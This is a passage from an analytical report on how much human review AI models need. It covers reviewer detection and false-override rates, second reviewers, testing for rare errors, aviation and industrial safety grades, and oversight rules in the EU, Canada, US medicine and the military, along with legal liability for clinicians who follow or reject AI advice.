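In the scan example, q is 0.95. With a false override rate of 2%, r is 0.0515 and the right-hand side is at most 0.9485, so review is not worth doing even if it is free. With a rate of 1%, r is 0.042, and review is worth doing if it costs less than 0.8% of the loss from an error. A $20 review would then be worth doing if an error cost more than $2,500. This version of the calculation assumes that every error causes the same loss.

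The rule suggests sending reviewers the model's least certain outputs. Suppose the 2,000 least certain scans contain 300 of the 500 errors. A radiologist who reviews only those, with a false override rate of 2%, catches 105 errors and introduces 34. That leaves 429 wrong decisions, compared with 515 from reviewing everything, and takes a fifth of the work.

How much human review a model needs depends largely on how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Since a model can be confidently wrong, as the Air Force's target-recognition model was, reviewers should also see a random sample of the confident outputs.

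Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a person should spend checking. In one example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error that is present, ten minutes to repair it and 600 minutes to deal with it later if it gets through. Checking then pays only if the model is wrong more often than

5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85%

As long as the model's error rate is above 0.85%, a worker who balances these costs perfectly lets through errors in 0.85% of tasks. In that range, a better model saves checking time but does not make the final work more accurate. Making errors easier to find, so that it takes two and a half minutes instead of five, would lower the share of tasks with missed errors to 0.42%.

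Overestimating a model's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. When a model's error rate is above 8.5%, a worker who thinks it is ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, including time lost later to errors. A worker who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses about seven minutes. Lijo leaves out false overrides, which would make checking less worthwhile, and tested the predictions only on AI reviewers. When told that drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, the AI reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of them, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

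### Adding a second reviewer

Adding a second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If two reviewers each miss 65% of the model's 500 errors and their misses are independent, about 42% (0.65 × 0.65) get past both, which leaves 211 errors. But if the second reviewer catches only a tenth of what the first missed, about 293 remain.

The less favourable figure is quite plausible, even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose 150 of the errors are obvious and each reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other 350 are subtle and each reviewer catches 9% of them. The first reviewer catches about 35% of all the errors. Nearly all the remaining errors are subtle, so the second reviewer catches only about 11% of the remaining errors.

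Showing both people the model's output increases the overlap, because the same wrong suggestion can mislead both. If they also see the same image and heat map, neither has evidence that could expose an error the other missed. Similar training may also lead them to look for the same signs.

People may also try less hard when they know that someone else is checking. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) asked 36 people, nearly all students, to monitor a simulated chemical plant. Those who worked alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 automated diagnoses, while those told that a partner was checking too averaged 85. Each pair covered an average of 125 between them, not significantly more than one person working alone. Two people checking independently, and as hard as those who worked alone, would have covered about 137. The automation never failed,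 so the experiment measured effort rather than errors caught. However, Cymek and colleagues cite an earlier study in which pairs made as many errors as individuals.

A second reviewer can also overturn more correct outputs. If either person can override the model, their decisions are independent and each has a false override rate of 2%, they wrongly change 376 correct outputs. Adding the 211 errors they miss gives 587 wrong decisions, more than with one reviewer or none. If both must agree to an override, they wrongly change only about four correct outputs, but they catch only 61 errors and miss 439, which gives 443 wrong decisions. When the reviewers disagree, it would probably be better to get new evidence, such as another scan. A second reviewer also adds more when they work from different evidence and answer before seeing the other answers.

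### How much testing a rare error demands

For a grave error, an organisation may want proof that the model makes it less than, say, once in 10,000 cases. A test with no errors does not prove that the rate is zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

If no errors occur in n cases, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication use this rule for samples of more than 30 patients.

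A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires 30,000 cases without an error. At 200 scans a day, a hospital would need 150 days, and someone would have to establish the right answer for every scan. If one error turned up, the test would need about 47,000 cases with no other errors.

The real requirement is often larger, because only cases in which the error could occur count. To show that a model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 strokes, a hospital needs about 3,000 patients with strokes. If one patient in 100 has had a stroke, the hospital has to scan about 300,000 people. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* also warns that related cases, such as invoices on one supplier's template, provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. The same is true of scans from one machine.

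Testing for several serious errors at once also requires more cases. A cautious way to be 95% confident that five error rates are all below 1 in 1,000 is to require 99% confidence for each, which takes about 4,600 clean cases per kind of error instead of 3,000.

The 3/n figure is an upper limit, not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it as a cautious estimate in later calculations can backfire. For example, 100 clean cases put the upper limit on the error rate at 3%. With a detection rate of 35% and a false override rate of 1%, a 3% error rate would barely justify review. But if the true rate were 0.5%, reviewing 10,000 cases would catch about 18 errors and introduce about 100. Winkler and colleagues prefer an estimate that uses everything already known about the problem.

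Separate safeguards can reduce the amount of testing needed. If a model errs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases and a reviewer misses fewer than 1 in 10 of its errors, fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases will contain an uncaught error. Showing this takes about 3,000 cases in which the model makes no errors and 30 planted errors, all of which the reviewer catches, though the confidence in the combined result is somewhat below 95%. The planted errors must be as hard to spot as the real ones. A reviewer who catches 35% of errors would have practically no chance of catching all 30.

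### Safety grades in aviation and industry

Engineers have long demanded stronger proof when a failure could do more harm. Laws such as the EU AI Act also sort systems by risk, but engineering standards set a maximum failure rate for each level. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the following limits for large aircraft in *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Failure | Typical effect | Permitted rate, roughly |
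|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort, slightly smaller safety margin | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Nobody could demonstrate the last figure by flying. Under the 3/n rule, doing so would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or more than 800 years for 1,000 aircraft that each fly ten hours a day. The FAA therefore also looks at how the manufacturer designed the system. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and the design process must be stricter where a fault would do more harm.

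The part on pilots is the most relevant to case review. The FAA considers it currently infeasible to estimate the probability of crew errors. If safety depends on the crew's response, the manufacturer has to verify that a warning will appear and that the crew will recognise it and can act in time. If the crew can't, the manufacturer must change the task or the aircraft. A radiologist looking at a wrong prediction usually gets no warning.

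Industrial plants use a scale based on how much a safety system reduces risk. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) describes four safety integrity levels in its overview of the standard IEC 61508. The lowest cuts the frequency of an accident by a factor of 10 to 100, and the highest by 10,000 to 100,000. If an unprotected machine would kill someone about once in ten years, a system with a factor of 80 would lower this to about once in 800 years.

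Regulators give human operators less credit than that. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in ten, and at best one time in 100. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm and the operator's response together count as a low-integrity safeguard if they reduce risk by a factor of no more than ten. A plant that claims a larger reduction has to treat them as a full safety system.

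The reviewer in the scan example reduces missed errors by a factor of only about 1.5, from 500 to 325. The emergency doctors who removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions from draft summaries reduced those errors by a factor of 5.5. Neither reduction would justify the credit that HSE gives an operator with a good alarm, so it seems unwise to count case review as strong protection unless a hospital has measured how well it works.

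Industrial experience also supports putting more effort into audits. The IEC overview cites a study of 34 control-system incidents, in which about 65% of the primary causes were present before the system entered service. The largest group, 44%, came from faulty specifications. A shortcut is a similar fault, and a second copy of the model would not help because both copies would fail together.

Aviation has not yet settled how to apply such grades to learned models. On its *WG 114* page, the standards body EUROCAE lists its machine-learning standard, ED-324, as a draft due by the end of 2026.

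### What to change as the harm grows

A hospital that can't tolerate the remaining errors can change the inputs to the calculation in several ways. Suppose it uses a model to look for bleeding in brain scans.

1. It can demand stronger proof before use, by testing the model on thousands more scans from several hospitals and on the subgroups most likely to reveal a shortcut. This provides a better estimate of the error rate and may lead to repairs that lower it.
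2. It can require independent evidence in each case. A doctor examines the patient before seeing the output, or a second scan has to confirm it. This should raise the detection rate.
3. It can limit the model to reversible steps. If the model only moves urgent scans to the front of the queue, a mistake delays a diagnosis but doesn't replace it, provided that a radiologist still reads every scan soon enough.
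4. It can narrow the use to patients, scanners and decisions for which the evidence is good.
5. It can decide not to use the model.

Better evidence in each case can partly replace proof before use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in a paper for a September 2026 conference (EASA (2026)), says a tool may need no formal approval if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without verifying them this way, the required proof should grow with the risk. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Asking a doctor to approve a prediction from the same scan would not be independent verification.

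EASA's proposed rules would also narrow how AI is used. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, they would initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and would bar safety-related systems from learning while in service.

People often can't get independent evidence or take reversible steps when time is short, as it was for the Patriot crew, or when the action destroys something. In those cases, it makes more sense to restrict the model's use or not use it at all. But not using a model can also cause harm. For example, rejecting the system that helped radiologists find extra cancers in the Swedish screening trial could lead to deaths. A hospital should compare the errors that remain after oversight with those its staff would make without the model.

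### The objection that harms have no price

Many people doubt that anyone can put a number on H or h. There is no obvious way to weigh a death against an unnecessary operation, and a formula that requires this comparison may look precise while hiding an arbitrary choice. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* concedes that in medicine the gains and losses from a decision are usually impossible to measure.

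The formula doesn't require anyone to price a death in money, because dividing all its terms by h leaves only the ratio of the two harms and the relative cost of review. A rough ratio is often enough. In the scan example with a 2% false override rate, review does more good than harm, before counting its cost, if a missed cancer is more than 1.09 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and hardly anyone would dispute that it is.

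When people disagree about how much harm an error does, an analyst can report the value at which the decision changes. Lijo gives the example of a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks. The tool saves time overall if the extra errors take less than 600 minutes each to deal with. Readers can compare that threshold with their own experience without accepting anyone else's estimate of the harm.

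Some harms are so serious that no savings elsewhere should offset them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes a separate limit for each critical error, because an average can hide critical failures. If identifying the right patient counts for 10% of a model's score, a model that always gets the patient wrong and everything else right scores 90%, which beats a model that scores 85% on everything. With a separate limit on patient errors, the first model would fail regardless of its average.

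Choosing the limit is still a value judgment. The IEC defines a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, so patients and civilians have a claim to be heard alongside engineers and hospital managers. Patients and civilians may also object to how the harm is distributed. The formula adds up harm across everyone, so a positive net benefit can hide a loss for one group, such as the patients over 80 in the respiratory-failure example. A hospital can calculate the result for each group separately, but it still has to decide whether a gain for one group justifies a loss for another.

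## What laws and official rules require

Governments have settled some of these value judgments through laws and official policies. Most rules call for closer human oversight where an error could do more harm, though they sort uses into a few broad categories instead of calculating a net benefit. They usually set out what an overseer must be able to do, but few require evidence that overseers can do it.

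### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that matches faces or ranks emergency patients by urgency. The provision on human oversight, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives in full, requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

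- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely

The provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that overseers can do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". The organisation that uses the system chooses the overseers. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that the organisation must give them enough training, authority and support.

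The second item offers limited protection, since an overseer can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it. In one of the tissue-sample experiments, most participants noticed the AI's errors but often followed it anyway. The first item may also be too much to expect of one person, since few participants in the heart-sound trial mentioned without being asked that the AI had got worse.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If they judge independently, 9% of false matches get through, but the pair also blocks nearly 10% of true matches. A second reviewer adds less protection if both people tend to make the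 same mistakes.

EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These are some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm, for example by leading to a wrongful arrest.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Council gave final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification and emergency triage. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. These products include medical devices, so the later date would normally apply to a hospital's image classifier.

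One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development, so companies don't yet have an official standard for human oversight.

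Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't require anyone to measure detection rates, so it is unclear what a provider will have to show. For most Annex III systems, the provider assesses its own compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may prove little, and experiments on whether oversight works, which take far more resources. Finding out whether people press a stop button when they should, for example, would take an experiment, because a checklist could confirm only that the button exists.

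The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, also thinks oversight should depend on the risk. In a checklist on human intervention, EDPS (2026) recommends "more formalised, robust, and fail-safe oversight processes" where the risk to people's rights is high, and accepts lighter ones elsewhere. It adds that how well oversight works depends heavily on its design and how an organisation carries it out.

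### Canada's impact levels

Canada has a more precise scale for automated decisions by its federal government, such as those about benefits or permits. Before using a system, a department must answer 65 questions about its risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The answers produce a score that puts the system in one of four levels. The table combines the score ranges in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* with the main requirements in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

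| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Who decides | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Outside experts to consult | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
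| Staff training | None | Documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Departments could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts.

The levels reflect whether a decision is reversible and how long its effects last. This fits the earlier argument for limiting models to reversible steps when oversight is weak.

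The scoring can produce odd results near a boundary. For example, a system that gets 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%, is in Level III. If the department also gets at least 62 of the 77 points for measures such as consultation, data-quality checks and privacy protection, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. That lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, which moves the system to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. This is odd because good data may make errors rarer without reducing the harm an error does to the person it affects.

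Departments that don't know the answer to a question must also choose the option with the lowest score. On questions about risk, this treats an unknown danger as a small one, and a more cautious tool would require the highest score instead.

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, partly to improve testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed wording that kept the division between Levels II and III. The proposal would have required people to review the system's recommendations for accuracy at the higher levels. Departments would also have had to record every human override and use the records to find faults. Such records would help with the pooled monitoring described earlier, although they would contain only the errors that someone noticed. The proposal made training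 recurring at Level III as well, but it dropped the requirement to prove that Level IV staff had completed theirs.

Even that proof would have shown only that reviewers attended a course, not that they could catch the system's errors. The outside experts provide better protection because their review, a form of model audit, takes place before the system goes into use, and the department must publish their findings or a summary.

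The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that these rules also cover systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid them by having an official sign off on each decision.

### US rules on medical software

In the United States, having a human reviewer can exempt software from regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many kinds of software, but a 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

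Software must meet four criteria to be exempt from regulation as a medical device. One excludes software that analyses medical images, so the X-ray and skin-cancer classifiers discussed earlier would remain regulated. Another, quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, requires that the software be intended to let a professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

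According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers meet this criterion by stating, in the software or its labelling, the software's intended use, the patients it is for and the data it needs. The software or labelling should also describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm.

National Law Review reports that the FDA can also count time pressure and the software's level of automation against independent review. An explanation is of little use to a clinician who has no time to read it. However, the agency still hasn't defined which decisions are time-critical, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

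The FDA also used to require exempt software to offer a list of options, but it will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. This may do little harm, since radiologists who got a list of five diagnoses from GPT-4 were no better at rejecting wrong advice than those who got a single diagnosis.

The exemption is weak because it depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible and does not require the developer to measure how many errors clinicians catch. CORA, the dermatology assistant, offered the kind of transparency the law encourages, but physicians who used it still missed most of its errors. A similar product could avoid FDA review by relying on a human check that often fails.

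The FDA sometimes asks for better evidence about devices it does regulate. For software that marks suspicious areas on images, its guidance recommends studies that compare readers' accuracy with and without the software. Principles it published with Canadian and British regulators in 2021 also advise developers to focus on how well a person and a model perform together. These tests are useful, but they measure whether the software helps overall. CORA would probably have passed because it made physicians more accurate.

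A draft FDA guidance from January 2025 ties the evidence more closely to the harm. It covers AI models that drug companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The agency would assess a model's risk from two things:

- its influence, meaning how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence
- the consequence of a wrong decision

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which patients go home after taking it and which stay under observation. The model's influence and the consequences of a wrong decision are both high, so the company would need strong evidence that the model works. In another example, a model checks how full vials of an injectable drug are. A wrong dose could do serious harm, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials independently, so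 the model has less influence and its risk is lower.

This method gives proper weight to independent evidence, which seems to be one of the things that help reviewers most. But a company could misapply it by counting a person's approval as independent evidence. A doctor who approves nearly everything the model recommends adds very little, whatever the procedure requires. The draft also covers only evidence about drugs, not a doctor's use of AI with a patient.

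### Military rules

The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so armed forces mostly follow their own policies. In the United States, the main policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its 2023 version requires that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off.

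The directive is stricter about testing than the civilian rules. Weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. This kind of test is needed to reveal shortcuts that an enemy could exploit. Senior Pentagon officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But these requirements focus on the weapon more than the operator, and the directive sets no detection rate for operators, such as the share of false targets they must reject.

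Some systems don't need the senior review, including weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden attacks. A Patriot battery defending a base would probably qualify for the second exemption, although the 2003 Patriot shootings are among the best-documented failures of human supervision. Because the directive governs weapons, it appears not to cover a program such as Maven, which recommends targets but doesn't fire. If press accounts are right, the error in the school strike in Minab came through that kind of recommendation.

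Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), puts into practice principles that the Ministry of Defence adopted in 2022. It applies to AI throughout the ministry, so it would cover a targeting aid as well as a weapon. The relevant people must understand a system's outputs well enough for their role, and the ministry must define who is responsible and how they exercise control. Project teams assess the ethical risks, and more senior people must approve the riskiest projects. Someone therefore has a clear duty to ask whether operators can do their job, but JSP 936, like the US directive, sets no detection rate that operators must reach.

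There are still no international rules specifically for autonomous weapons. At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing some, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. For now, the agreement places no requirements on anyone who operates or tests these weapons.

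### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on government use of algorithms, thinks rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued roughly as follows:

1. The policies rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Research suggests that people usually can't do this well.
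3. The policies therefore don't provide the protection they promise.
4. They still make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms, because the presence of a human reassures the public and lets agencies and vendors blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

The evidence only partly supports the second step, since clinicians caught most of the errors in some experiments and few in others. A law is open to Green's criticism if it requires "human oversight" without accounting for how obvious the errors will be or what other evidence the reviewer will have.

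The fourth step is harder to establish because it concerns what agencies would have done without the policy. Some might have used the same algorithm with no reviewer. The effect also depends on how a rule treats human review. Under the US exemption, the possibility of human review removes the need for FDA scrutiny, much as Green fears. Canada's directive applies even if a person makes the final decision, so adding a reviewer doesn't exempt a department from the other safeguards.

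The best reply to Green is that imperfect review can still prevent a lot of harm, as long as people don't rely on it too much. The doctors who removed most of the unsupported additions from emergency discharge summaries could only do this because they had the authority to change the draft. A person can also listen to someone who thinks a decision is wrong, which matters even when the error rate is low. Removing the right to override a machine would lose these benefits.

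Green instead proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need approval before going ahead. The disagreement is therefore about who has to prove what. When someone could lose their life or liberty, it seems reasonable to put the burden on the organisation that wants to use the model, especially since a test with a few dozen planted errors can reveal a very poor detection rate. For a low-risk tool, the same process could be a greater burden than the errors it prevents.

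### Who pays when the reviewer is wrong

In 2024, the national federation of US medical boards, which license and discipline doctors, adopted guidance that treats the physician as ultimately responsible for the use of AI. Under this guidance, physicians should be ready to explain why they followed or rejected an AI's advice, and they breach their professional duties if they fail to apply their own judgment to its output.

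Fear of a lawsuit could push them the other way. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article of 23 November, reports that mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who had disagreed with an AI. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues had more than 1,300 members of the public judge invented lawsuits over a missed brain bleed and a missed lung cancer. *NEJM AI* published the study in June 2025. The table shows the brain bleed results, taken from Bettelheim and from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

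| What the jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since the case involved no AI | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung-cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

In every version of the study on doctors who disagree with AI, the patient had the condition and the radiologist had missed it. The study therefore shows a greater legal risk only for doctors who reject a correct alarm. Rejecting a false alarm rarely injures anyone, and the study doesn't show that doctors get into trouble for it.

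But doctors don't know in advance which alarms are false. Rejecting a correct alarm could lead to a lawsuit, while accepting a false one may only lead to another scan. A cautious radiologist could therefore reasonably accept alarms they believe are wrong. More false alarms would then get through review, causing patients extra tests and anxiety. The pressure to agree with the AI is weaker when it reports nothing wrong, because a jury is unlikely to blame a doctor who orders a scan anyway.

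Telling jurors about the AI's error rates made them more lenient toward the radiologist. Hospitals therefore have a good reason to insist on those figures, which also help in deciding how much review a model needs.

How a radiologist uses the AI also affects the verdict. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study, published in March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors read about the same brain bleed. The AI had flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleed. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when they had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when they had read it once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage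 points.

In both versions, the patient suffered the same brain damage. Reading the scan twice made the radiologist look more careful but did not catch the error. As the mixed results on cognitive forcing suggest, a procedure can protect a doctor in court without helping patients much. A hospital that adopts double reading for legal reasons should still measure whether it catches more errors.

Other parties can sometimes use the doctor's role to avoid liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The tool's developer was not liable because the software licence left final medical decisions to doctors. This is close to what Green warns about. However, the article also quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who says US courts are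 increasingly holding AI companies responsible for what their systems do.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for laws that would protect physicians who use an AI product as intended when it harms a patient. It wants developers to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals and insurers would be responsible for harmful errors if they had required doctors to use the product.

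The AMA's case is strongest when a doctor can't check the output, as when an AI recommends a treatment based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor never sees. Holding the doctor responsible for that error wouldn't make anyone better at catching it, whereas the developer or hospital could fix the missing data. The argument is weaker when the doctor can see the evidence, as with an X-ray, because complete protection from liability would remove one reason to look at it carefully. A law could protect only doctors who lacked the information or time to find the error, but courts would then have to decide how much a reasonable doctor should have noticed.
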